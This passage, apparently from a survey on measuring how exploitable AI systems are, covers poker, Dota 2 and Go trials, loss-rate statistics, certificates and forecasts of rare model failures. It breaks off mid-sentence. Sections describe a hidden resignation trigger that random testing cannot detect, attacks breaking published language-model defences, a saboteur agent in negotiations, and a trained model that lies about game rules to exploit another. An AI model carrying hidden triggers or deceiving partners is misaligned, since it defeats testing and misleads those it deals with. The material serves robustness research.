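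Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a longer match, in which Libratus played four professionals who specialized in this form of poker. The four played 120,000 hands between them over 20 days in January 2017. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus won by 147 milliblinds per hand and beat all four individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's total lead as $1,766,250 in chips.

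Unlike DeepStack, Libratus changed during the match. In the first two betting rounds it mostly followed a stored strategy that covered only certain bet sizes, and it rounded any other bet to the nearest of those sizes. If it had planned for bets of $200 and $300, it might treat a bet of $240 as $200. An opponent can look for sizes where this rounding leads to bad replies. Brown and Sandholm tested the effect of rounding in a small version of poker. A program that rounded one unplanned bet size had an exploitability of 1,465 milliblinds per hand, compared with 119 for a program that calculated a fresh reply.

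Each day, Libratus recorded which first-round bet sizes its opponents used most and how far these were from the sizes in its strategy. It picked several, calculated replies to them overnight, and added the finished replies to its strategy by morning. The professionals' bets in effect guided the program's search for its own weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm point out that these repairs protect Libratus against every opponent, because the program was filling gaps in its own strategy rather than adapting to the habits of four people.

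Four specialists could not beat Libratus while it was being repaired every night, but the match doesn't show how they would have done against a fixed copy of the first day's version, where they could have kept using any weaknesses they found. A developer who plans to repair a system after release has good reason to test it with the repairs running. If customers will run a fixed copy, the test should use one too.

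### AlphaStar's anonymous games

DeepMind tested AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in anonymous ranked games against human players. Blizzard, the game's publisher, said the anonymity was meant to keep conditions the same in every game. Players could choose whether to take part but would not know which opponent was the program. Games against it counted towards their ratings as usual.

Garisto reports that an intermediate version had played 50 games when some players identified it. They had noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and in replays they saw the accounts' owner doing things that would be extremely hard for a person. Vice reports that DeepMind withdrew that version because players had identified it, and used several accounts to hide the final version.

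Secrecy helps to measure ordinary skill, because opponents play as they would against anyone else. But it makes open play a much weaker test for exploits, because someone who doesn't know that an opponent is a program has no reason to try strange strategies on it and can't arrange a rematch to see whether a trick works twice. DeepMind also replaced each frozen version with a newer one as training went on, so a weakness in one might not have survived into the next. The final version's high rating is therefore strong evidence of skill but weak evidence of robustness. People can look for weaknesses in the replays DeepMind (2019) published of all the games, but they can't try them out.

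### What makes an open trial informative

The four trials differ in ways that affect what their results can show.

| Trial | Challengers | Knew they faced the program? | Program stayed the same? | Reward for winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five Arena | 3,193 teams, open to all | Yes | Yes | Place on a public leaderboard |
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | Yes | Yes | Cash for the best three finishers |
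| Libratus | 4 specialists | Yes | No, repaired overnight | Share of a $200,000 pool |
| AlphaStar | Ranked players who opted in | No | No, newer versions replaced older ones | Rating points |

Challengers need repeated attempts. The Arena's 7,257 games averaged only about 2.3 per team, far fewer than the 50 that N0tail thought OG would need. Adding more teams that each play twice tests whether somebody can win quickly, but finding subtler weaknesses requires some teams to play dozens of games. That was difficult in the Arena's 78 hours, since a typical game lasts about 45 minutes. Even a few weeks may be too short, as KataGo's years of public use showed.

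The best players also need a reason to take part. Another commenter in the Reddit discussion argued that professional teams had little incentive to practise the 17-hero version when real tournaments paid prize money, and suggested that changing this would take a prize of around a million dollars. Irpan expected professional teams to try for the publicity, since a team that lost could keep quiet about it. A simple win rate is less useful because it mixes serious attempts with casual games, so organisers could report results separately for challengers who played many games.

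The form of the prize also matters. Libratus's opponents earned more by doing better than the weakest of the four, so the prize did not reward them for helping that player. A prize for the first method that someone else can copy successfully would reward both finding a weakness and explaining it. It would also help show whether the method works for other people or depends on one person's unusual skill.

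Complete records help developers learn from the games their systems lose. People could describe the steps that produced the ten-game streak, so developers could judge which parts came from scripted rules and which the program might learn to handle. Records also need to include how games ended, because without the count of abandoned games, nobody could tell that more than 40% of OpenAI Five's wins came from opponents who left.

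### Two public tests from 2026

Many public games between people and AI systems still measure ordinary skill. Shin Jin-seo prepared for months for his July 2026 series against KataGo, much as an attacker would, but three games gave him few chances to test what he had learned.

GameTheAI, a hobby website, comes closer to open play, though on a small scale. In early 2026 it published results from 805 games between people and language models. The models won 7.4% of 163 games of Connect Four, 6.5% of 154 games of a word game and 3.9% of 233 games of tic-tac-toe. They won none of the 137 games of Battleship or the 118 games of Mastermind.

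These figures are weak evidence about exploitability. Tic-tac-toe is a draw under perfect play, so a model could have a very low win rate without losing often. The site also pooled games against many models, most of which played only 20 to 40 games each, and newer models have since replaced them. Finding a repeatable trick would require many games against the same model and a record of what the winners did.

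### What people find and what programs find

People need far fewer games than a trained attacker to find an exploit. According to GamesBeat, the Arena games totaled 10.7 years of game time, as much as OpenAI Five played in about 12 minutes of training. During the Arena, one team worked out a plan that beat the program ten times in a row. Challengers can reason about what a program has probably never seen. They can also learn from one game to the next and know that they are facing a machine, two advantages nadipity listed in the Reddit discussion. In 2018, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* gave similar advice, saying that nobody could beat the program on mechanical skill, so a team would have to use items and hidden areas in unexpected ways.

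People are also good at finding methods that take many steps to work. Leading creeps around the map, for example, brings no reward until a tower falls much later. A learning program that tries moves at random might never do this long enough to discover that it works, which is probably also why the trained attacker failed in the chess experiment.

Programs do better against human challengers when an attack depends on exact timing, precise probabilities or an enormous number of attempts. In 2015, a team of professionals beat the poker program Claudico by 91 milliblinds per hand, according to Moravčík and colleagues. Local best response, an attacking program, won more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand from other programs that grouped similar hands much as Claudico did, though it could look up its target's move probabilities, which no human opponent can do. It lost more than 350 per hand to DeepStack.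 Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable or finding its weaknesses requires an attacker that looks further ahead.

The Arena results understated how exploitable OpenAI Five was. After the trial, OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 program from scratch, using the final version of its training software and about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI Five had needed. The new program won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. It had trained through self-play, so it was probably a better all-round player rather than a specialist in one weakness. Even so, under the game-theoretic definition, OpenAI Five was almost as exploitable as a program can be, although it had lost only 0.6% of its games to the public.

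## What a finite number of trials can and cannot show

OpenAI Five lost 0.6% of its 7,257 Arena games, and another four days of play would have given a slightly different figure. Simple statistics can be used to calculate a range of plausible loss rates from such a result. The range applies to the kind of opponents who took part, so it doesn't limit how often a better-prepared opponent could win.

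### A record without losses

A target that loses none of 1,000 games could still have a true loss rate above zero. If the games are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, a target with loss rate p gets through n games without losing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of no losses in 1,000 games is about 0.004% at a loss rate of 1%, and about 37% at a loss rate of 0.1%. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but very weak evidence against 0.1%.

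If a program loses none of its n test games, the usual upper bound on its true loss rate is the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of no losses. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to small medical trials, gives this bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With more than about 30 games, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 games without a loss, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That result is consistent with nearly 3,000 losses in a million further games.

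Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that a trial did not find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The 3/n rule accounts for the number of patients but not the quality of the search. In a test of a game-playing program, the quality of the search depends on how hard the opponents tried to win and how much they knew.

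### The Arena's loss rate

When a target loses some games, the same reasoning gives both a lower and an upper bound on its loss rate. A 95% interval excludes loss rates so low that this many losses would be very unlikely, and rates so high that this few losses would be very unlikely. The table applies this method to the counts that Berner and colleagues published for the Arena.

| What counts as a trial | Human successes | Trials | Rate | 95% interval |
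|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every game | 42 | 7,257 | 0.6% | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| Every game that nobody abandoned | 42 | 4,117 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Every team (success = at least one win) | 29 | 3,193 | 0.9% | 0.6% to 1.3% |

Leaving out the 3,140 abandoned games moves the estimate by more than the first interval's margin of error, so the choice of which games to count matters more here than chance does. The count by team instead measures how often a team beats the program at least once in however many games it chooses to play. Teams averaged only about 2.3 games each, so a trial with more games per team would probably have given a higher figure.

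The intervals for games are too narrow, because the games were not independent. One team got ten of the 42 human wins with a single plan, which is closer to one discovery than to ten separate pieces of evidence. A rough correction treats each team's games as a block. If the games were independent, the number of human wins would vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 6.5, the square root of 42. With blocks, the variance is roughly the sum of the squares of the teams' wins. The ten-win team contributes 100 and the other 28 winning teams between 40 and 52, so the standard deviation is about 12, and the interval for all games widens to roughly 0.25% to 0.9%. Even this is a guess, since most of the variance comes from one team and nobody knows how often a trial would attract another like it.

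The loss rate also depends on which opponents play. If a tenth of the games had been against teams that knew the plan behind the ten wins, and those teams had won half of them, OpenAI Five would have lost more than 5% of its games without playing any differently.

### How long a poker match must be

In poker, testers want to know a player's average winnings per hand, and the luck of the cards hides it. Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, and the player's true edge is 0.05 big blinds per hand, about what a strong professional aims for. The average over n hands then has a standard deviation of 10/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side. To separate the edge from zero, this margin has to shrink to 0.05:

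n = (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)² = 392² ≈ 154,000 hands.

Detecting an edge half as large would take four times as many hands. Even for an edge of 0.05, 154,000 hands is enough only half the time, because a player with exactly that edge will average less than 0.05 in half of all matches. An 80% chance of detecting the edge requires about 314,000 hands. "Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved", the paper that introduced Cepheus, assumes 2,400 hands a day for a lifetime of play. At that pace, 154,000 hands would take 64 days.

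Human matches are rarely long enough to measure a poker program's win rate precisely. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, point out that Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, yet after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In their simulations of no-limit hold'em, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that much variation, the 95% margin of error after 80,000 hands is about 9 big blinds per 100 hands in either direction, roughly the size of Claudico's loss.

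Programs can play longer matches than people can. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models at two-player no-limit hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair of models and 180,000 for each model. They criticise benchmarks that rely on a few thousand hands. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, for example, 3,800 hands leave a margin of error of about 0.32 big blinds per hand, more than six times a professional's edge.

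As in the Cepheus matches, the team played each series of 100 hands twice, with the seats swapped. The models could read earlier hands in the same series, so hands within a series were not independent. The team therefore calculated its intervals by resampling whole series instead of single hands. This is a more careful version of the correction by team used for the Arena.

### Taking luck out of the score

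AIVAT, a method from Burch and colleagues, reduces the number of hands needed by correcting each result for luck. It uses fixed estimates of what each situation is worth to a player. After each deal, it compares the estimated value of the cards dealt with the average over all possible deals and subtracts the difference from the player's score. If an average starting hand has an estimated value of 0 and a pair of aces 2 big blinds, a player who wins 5 big blinds with aces gets a score of 3.

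AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the random choices of any player whose policy the researchers know. It also averages the result over the other hands that this player could have held while playing the same way. Each correction averages zero over all possible deals and choices, so the corrected scores have the same long-run average as the real winnings. This holds even when the estimates are poor, though poor estimates remove less of the luck.

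In the simulations of no-limit hold'em, correcting for the deal alone cut the standard deviation from 13 big blinds to about 10.6. The full method, with one player's policy known, cut it to about 4, so detecting an edge of 0.05 would take about 25,000 hands instead of 260,000. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that researchers used AIVAT to evaluate DeepStack. It also reports that AIVAT showed Pluribus was superhuman in an experiment with five human opponents, even though Pluribus had lost chips overall.

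The guarantee fails if someone chooses the estimates after seeing the results. Using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment, Kim and Sandholm found estimates that made all 14 players appear to win more than 2,000 milliblinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. For each player, they also found one set of estimates that made the player appear to be a statistically certain winner and another that made the same player appear to be a certain loser. They recommend fixing the estimates before the match. They also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates could reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43%, at the risk of a small bias.

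The savings matter when each decision costs money. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, puts the cost at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each version of a model. The paper treats 5,000 hands with AIVAT as equivalent to 150,000 without it, which is probably optimistic. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), whose company runs the same testing service, put the saving at a factor of ten, which would make 5,000 hands worth about 50,000.

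Such a score, however precise, measures play against only one opponent. Provost and colleagues' program plays close to a Nash equilibrium and doesn't adapt, so, like Cepheus, it profits only from mistakes that lose to near-perfect play. The best model they tested, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, but they think the models are probably much more exploitable than the scores indicate. For example, when an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold whenever it reraised, but the program never made that adjustment.

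### From the opponents tested to the best opponent

The Go experiments show that a bound on a system's loss rate against one opponent may not hold against another. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, it lost none of 1,000 games to the attacker that had exploited the passing. By the 3/n rule, its loss rate against that attacker was below 0.3%. The next attacker, which used a cyclic attack, won all 1,048 of its games against the same program playing without search, so KataGo's loss rate against it was above 99.7%. More games against the passing attacker would have tightened the 0.3% bound but given no information about the cyclic attack.

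Testing against more opponents gives stronger but still limited evidence of robustness. If 300 opponents drawn at random from some population all fail to beat a program, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of that population would succeed under the same conditions. In a population of a million players, that still allows for almost 10,000 who could win, and any one of them could publish the method. Exploitability also depends on the best possible opponent, which may not be in the population until somebody trains it.

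The same gap appears outside games. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that broke 12 published defences for language models, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks.

### A hidden trigger

A policy can pass almost any test based on random play and still be completely exploitable. Suppose a program plays perfectly unless its opponent begins with one particular sequence of 12 moves, in which case the program resigns. If the opponent has ten options at each move and chooses among them uniformly at random, it will play that sequence in about one game in 10¹².

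Suppose a program never loses unless its opponent enters a particular sequence of moves, which makes it resign. An opponent who moves at random enters the sequence once in a trillion games on average, so the program has a 99.9% chance of getting through a billion random games without resigning. If it does, the 3/n rule puts its loss rate against random opponents below three in a billion, which is correct because the real rate is one in a trillion. But an opponent who knows the sequence wins every game, so the program is as exploitable as one that always resigns.

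To have a 95% chance of finding the trigger sequence by random play, a tester would need about three trillion games, or roughly 95 years at 1,000 games per second. Making the sequence two moves longer would multiply the time by 100. Choosing the test games more cleverly doesn't remove the problem for a tester who can only observe games, because a program with the trigger plays identically to one without it in every game that doesn't contain the sequence.

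A planted trigger is an extreme case, and weaknesses that arise in training are usually easier to find. Even so, years of public use did not expose KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack.

### When partial success guides an attacker

An attacker can find a rare sequence quickly if the target gives signs of progress. Suppose the program with the trigger played slightly worse after each correct move. An attacker could try the ten options for the first move, keep the one that made the program play worse, and do the same for each later move. The attacker would need at most 120 games instead of a trillion.

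Signs that cover only part of the sequence still help the attacker a great deal. If the program played worse after each of the first six correct moves but gave no sign after that, the attacker would need at most 60 games to find those six and a million to find the rest. The difficulty therefore depends mostly on the longest stretch without a sign, which may be much shorter than the whole attack.

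Wang and colleagues gave their attacker signs of progress by training it against a series of older, weaker versions of KataGo. This works only if the steps between versions are small enough. An attack that had worked on an early version did poorly against later ones, and one that worked on the newest version beat a middle version easily but not an early one, so different versions evidently have partly different weaknesses. The chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained never won by chance, so it had no signs of progress to learn from.

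A tester who reports a failed attack should say whether the attacker made progress at any stage. An attacker that beat several weaker versions of the system before stalling at least searched where weaknesses exist, while one whose results never improved may have had nothing to learn from.

### How much a failed attack should change one's mind

A failed attack is evidence that a program is safe to the extent that the attack would have exposed a flaw. Suppose that half of all programs like the one under test have a serious flaw, and that an attack of this kind finds an existing flaw 60% of the time. Out of 200 such programs, 100 have a flaw. The attack breaks 60 of them and misses 40, and it also fails against the 100 sound programs. Of the 140 programs that survive, 40 have a flaw, so the failed attack lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 29%.

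The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Probability of a flaw before the attack | Attack finds 10% of flaws | Attack finds 60% of flaws | Attack finds 95% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 89% | 78% | 31% |

For Go programs trained by self-play, a 90% starting probability that a flaw exists is reasonable, because newly trained attackers beat every repaired version of KataGo that researchers tested. With that starting probability, a flaw is still very likely after a fairly good attack fails.

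Nobody has a list of a system's real flaws, so nobody can measure the share of them that an attack finds, but testers can estimate it by planting known flaws. Zimmermann and colleagues checked one attack on an image classifier this way, and it found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. If an attack with that success rate fails, a 50% probability that a flaw exists falls only to 49%. The estimate is probably too high if the tester plants flaws of a kind the attack is good at finding.

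A second failed attack is most informative if it tends to miss different flaws from the first. If the second attack also finds 60% of flaws, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, its failure lowers the probability from 29% to 14%. Running the same attack again from the same starting point could leave the probability at 29%. Attacks that get no signs of progress would find almost nothing against the program with the hidden trigger, so even a long series of failures would hardly change the estimate.

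### Certificates

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is, and a certificate gives an upper bound. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) presents algorithms that produce certificates by playing through a game repeatedly, without the full game tree that an exact best-response calculation needs.

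The algorithm controls both players and builds a partial map of the game from the positions it reaches. It records the highest and lowest possible payoffs wherever the map stops. If the game includes chance events with unknown probabilities, it uses observed frequencies plus a margin of error that shrinks each time an event comes up again. It bounds how much an attacker could earn by calculating a best response on the partial map, assuming that the attacker gets the highest possible payoff wherever the map stops. A real attacker can't earn more than this unless the margins of error are wrong, which has a probability of at most 2/t² after t games, or two in a million after 1,000.

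Suppose payoffs range from −1 to +1 and an attacker has two possible first moves. The algorithm has explored everything after move A, where the attacker can earn at most 0.1. After move B, a chance event leads 95% of the time to positions where the attacker can earn at most 0.05, and 5% of the time to positions the algorithm has never reached. Those unexplored positions could be worth as much as 1, so move B is worth at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.098. No attacker can therefore earn more than 0.1 with either move. If the algorithm had never tried move B, the bound would be 1.

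A certificate covers hidden triggers because the algorithm counts every unexplored branch as a possible loss. But the bound stays at its maximum as long as the attacker can force play into any unexplored branch. Certifying a program against 12-move triggers could take as many games as finding one by brute force, unless the program's own moves keep the game out of most branches.

The method requires a game simulator that lists the available moves at every position and gives correct, though possibly loose, limits on the payoffs that could follow. The published algorithms build a strategy and its certificate together. Applying the method to an existing program would also require that program's move probabilities at the positions the certificate covers.

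Under these conditions, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log t / t), so halving it takes a little more than four times as many games. Zhang and Sandholm proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate. Their proof uses a game with two slot machines, one that always pays 0.5 and one that pays 1 with probability slightly above or slightly below one half, and 0 otherwise. After t plays, nobody can reliably tell which machine is better if the difference is smaller than about √(log t / t), and a player who chooses the wrong one loses that difference.

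They tested the algorithms on a four-card version of Goofspiel (54,421 positions), in which players bid cards for prizes, and on a 13-rank version of Leduc poker (166,366 positions). In both, the algorithms found bounds smaller than the full range of payoffs after fewer games than there are positions, but that is a low standard for a useful bound. The speed also depends on the size of the map. Limit hold'em has more than a trillion times as many positions as either game, so such certificates are far from covering the games that people play.

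### Forecasting from near-failures

A tester who sees no failures may still be able to measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) used this information to predict how often language models would misbehave across far more requests than anyone had tested. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would give a particular harmful reply. This measurement can reveal a 1% risk of failure that a single trial would usually miss.

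The method has four steps:

1. Measure the failure probability p for every request in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in actual use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the score is −2.0 for the one-in-100 request and −1.5 for the one-in-1,000 request. These scores correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.1%. The line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity, so extending it gives −1.0 for one request in 10,000 and −0.5 for one in 100,000. On this forecast, the worst of 10,000 requests would fail about 7% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 19%.

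Jones and colleagues checked forecasts like this against test sets of up to 90,000 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were badly wrong, though mostly about very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

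These checks covered requests of the same kind as those in the test set, written in advance and not adapted to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their requests as they go. The forecast estimates the worst result in a larger random sample, whereas an attacker searches for the worst result directly.

Forecasts can fail even without an attacker. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models, the forecast was lower than the highest probability in the larger set. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

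Forecasts based on a finite number of trials can be wrong partly because some kinds of input are rare. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary prompts can predict the model's scores on the rare kind.

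Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the method tends to forecast too high when the highest scores do follow a straight line. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. A developer can't rely on this bias as a safety margin, because missing a kind of input can lower the forecast by more than the bias raises it. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its highest scores fit the line better, which cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer, and recommend checking it with measurements that the training didn't use.

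The approach would work for games only with a good measure of how close a program is to losing, and the program's own estimate may not be good enough. In a typical loss to the cyclic attack, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, so a forecast based on that estimate would have missed the weakness.

### The form of claim that the evidence allows

Testing a system by playing against it supports a claim that specifies the particular target, the attacker's type of access and amount of effort, the number of games and the result. The table gives three of the results in this form.

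| Target | Attacker's access and effort | Games | Result, with 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing rule, no search | Could query a copy of the network; 20.4 GPU-days of training, before the rule existed | 1,000 | Target lost 0% (under 0.3%) |
| KataGo with the passing rule, 4,096 visits | Could query a copy of the network; 2,223 GPU-days of training, against targets with the rule | 1,052 | Target lost 95.7% (94% to 97%) |
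| OpenAI Five, frozen copy, 17 heroes | Public play only; four days, about 2.3 games per team | 7,257 | Target lost 0.6% (roughly 0.25% to 0.9%) |

Wang and colleagues report how much computing power their attackers used in training and in play, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a similar program for longer or letting it search more deeply. A report should also state the target's search budget, because the same attacker can do much better against a program that searches less, and whether the attacker trained against the version of the target it faced. The passing attacker, for example, had trained only against versions without the rule.

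## Language-model agents in games where both sides can gain

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $50 for a lamp that cost the seller $30. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than no sale, so both want a deal but disagree about the price. A buyer that refuses every offer never overpays but also never gains anything. A buyer that accepts any price up to $50 always gets the lamp, but a seller who notices this will charge $50, so the buyer again gains nothing.

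Poker researchers define exploitability by comparing a policy's results with the payoff from perfect play. This definition does not carry over to games where both sides can gain, because no single payoff there corresponds to perfect play. In a price negotiation, for example, a sale at $45 and a sale at $35 can both be Nash equilibria. If the seller won't go below $45, the buyer's best response is to pay $45, and if the buyer won't go above $35, the seller's best response is to accept $35.

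Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in these games. They call an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is not cooperating. A test therefore has to measure both what the agent earns with a cooperative partner and how much it loses to a greedy one.

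### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Piche and colleagues use these payoffs in games of ten rounds.

The tit-for-tat policy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table compares it with two simpler policies over ten rounds, listing the target's total first. The calculating opponent knows the target's policy and chooses the moves that maximize its own total.

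| Target's policy | Against always defect | Against a calculating opponent | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 30 each |
| Always defect | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 to 14 | 27 to 32 | 30 each |

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Always cooperating would earn it 30. Its best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when the target can no longer respond. The opponent then earns 32 points and the target earns 27, which is 3 fewer than the target would earn if both always cooperated.

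Always defect has the best worst case of the three policies. It scores at least 10 points against any opponent, while tit-for-tat can score as low as 9. But when each policy plays a copy of itself, always defect scores 10 points and tit-for-tat scores 30, so a designer who considered only the worst case would give up 20 points in self-play to raise the guaranteed score by one.

Tit-for-tat works only if the players meet again. In a one-round game, it is the same as always cooperating. An opponent who can return under a new name after each round can earn 5 points every time by defecting, more than it could earn by cooperating.

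### Opponents that ruin themselves

In a zero-sum game, an attacker that minimises the target's score also maximises its own. When both sides can gain, these aims differ, and the most damaging attacker may be one that makes both sides worse off. For example, a seller who refuses every offer holds any buyer to a gain of zero, so the result doesn't measure how well the buyer bargains.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small cooperative game that has roughly these rules. The target picks A or B, and its partner picks C, D or E. Both earn 1 point for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner picks E. An attacker playing as the partner and trained to minimise the target's score always picks E. The target then loses a point whatever it does, so it can't learn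 anything from the attack.

Their remedy is to allow only rational attackers, whose policy is a best response to something the target could have played. C is the best reply to A, and D is the best reply to B, but E is not the best reply to anything. Against a target that always picks A, a rational attacker therefore picks D, and the target earns nothing. If the target instead picked A and B half the time each, it would earn 0.5 on average against either C or D. In a two-player zero-sum game, this restriction changes nothing, because the most damaging attack is already a best response to the target.

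Rational Policy Gradient, the team's training method, trains the attacker to maximize its own reward alongside a third program called the manipulator, and never rewards it for hurting the target. The manipulator predicts how the attacker's policy will change over its next training steps and adjusts its own play so that the attacker learns habits that work badly with the target. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the attacker with the target.

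In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a program trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational attacker. The program relied on its partner moving around it clockwise, and the attacker had learned to go counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. A human partner could easily go counterclockwise too.

The choice of attacker also matters in a simpler game, where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour. An ordinary attacker held every program tested to zero by collecting no coins, so its results could not distinguish good programs from bad ones. A self-play program that scored 0.98 in training scored 0.96 against one rational attacker but only 0.16 against another, which looked for partners that a different program could work with but the self-play program could not. A program trained with such partners scored 0.84 against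 the same kind of attack.

Whether sabotage hurts the saboteur depends on what it wants. A rival supplier may profit when a deal fails, so a designer who assumes there will be no saboteurs has to be sure that nobody gains from sabotage. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied five language-model agents, one of which secretly preferred that every negotiation fail. The agents negotiated 20 projects in turn, each needing four of the five votes. Each project had a deal that all four honest agents could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote.

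In one set of these negotiations, agents running on the model Grok-4.1-Fast agreed 45.5% of the time. The researchers then had the agents score one another's trustworthiness after each project. The honest agents ranked the saboteur lowest in at least 91% of their assessments, yet they agreed only 35.5% to 45% of the time. When the researchers also told them how to use the scores in proposals and votes, agreement rose to between 58% and 68.5%, depending on how the agents produced the scores. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less from the same instructions.

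### Attackers trained against language models

Piche and colleagues tested language models in three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the choices renamed A and B so that a model would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, two players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and the items were worth different amounts to each player. The third, Trust-and-Split, added private information and conversation.

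In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends the other a message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Both players see the hands and requests before the next round.

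The rules create a prisoner's dilemma. If both players always let the player with the winning hand take all ten coins, each averages 50 points per round, since each holds the winning hand half the time. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, for an average of 27.5. If only one player always asks for all ten, that player averages 52.5 and the other averages 25.

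The team first trained several language models by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model playing itself. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then asked for all the coins. A developer who trains an agent only to earn more in such a game may get one that exploits cooperative partners.

To measure how exploitable existing models were, the team trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each, the method researchers use in large zero-sum games. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, and its main target was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the attacker began to earn more at the target's expense, and the gap widened with further training. The team repeated the experiment from three random starts, and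 each run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor.

The attacker learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such proposals. In one example the team examined, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider that its opponent might be lying. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted the same kind of lie from an attacker that began to succeed after about 150 steps. The team ran that experiment only once because access to GPT-5 nano cost about $300.

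Both targets were set to low reasoning effort, and both have newer successors. More reasoning might have exposed such a simple lie. Even so, the attack shows that a much smaller model can learn to exploit a larger one by practising against it for a few days. The targets' mistake was to accept a partner's statement that contradicted the well-known rule that rock beats scissors.

### Agents that reward cooperation

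Piche and colleagues then tried to train agents that would cooperate without being easy to exploit. Reinforcement learning normally makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the player did after the move than it usually does. Advantage Alignment, a method that had worked on small networks, adds a second term:

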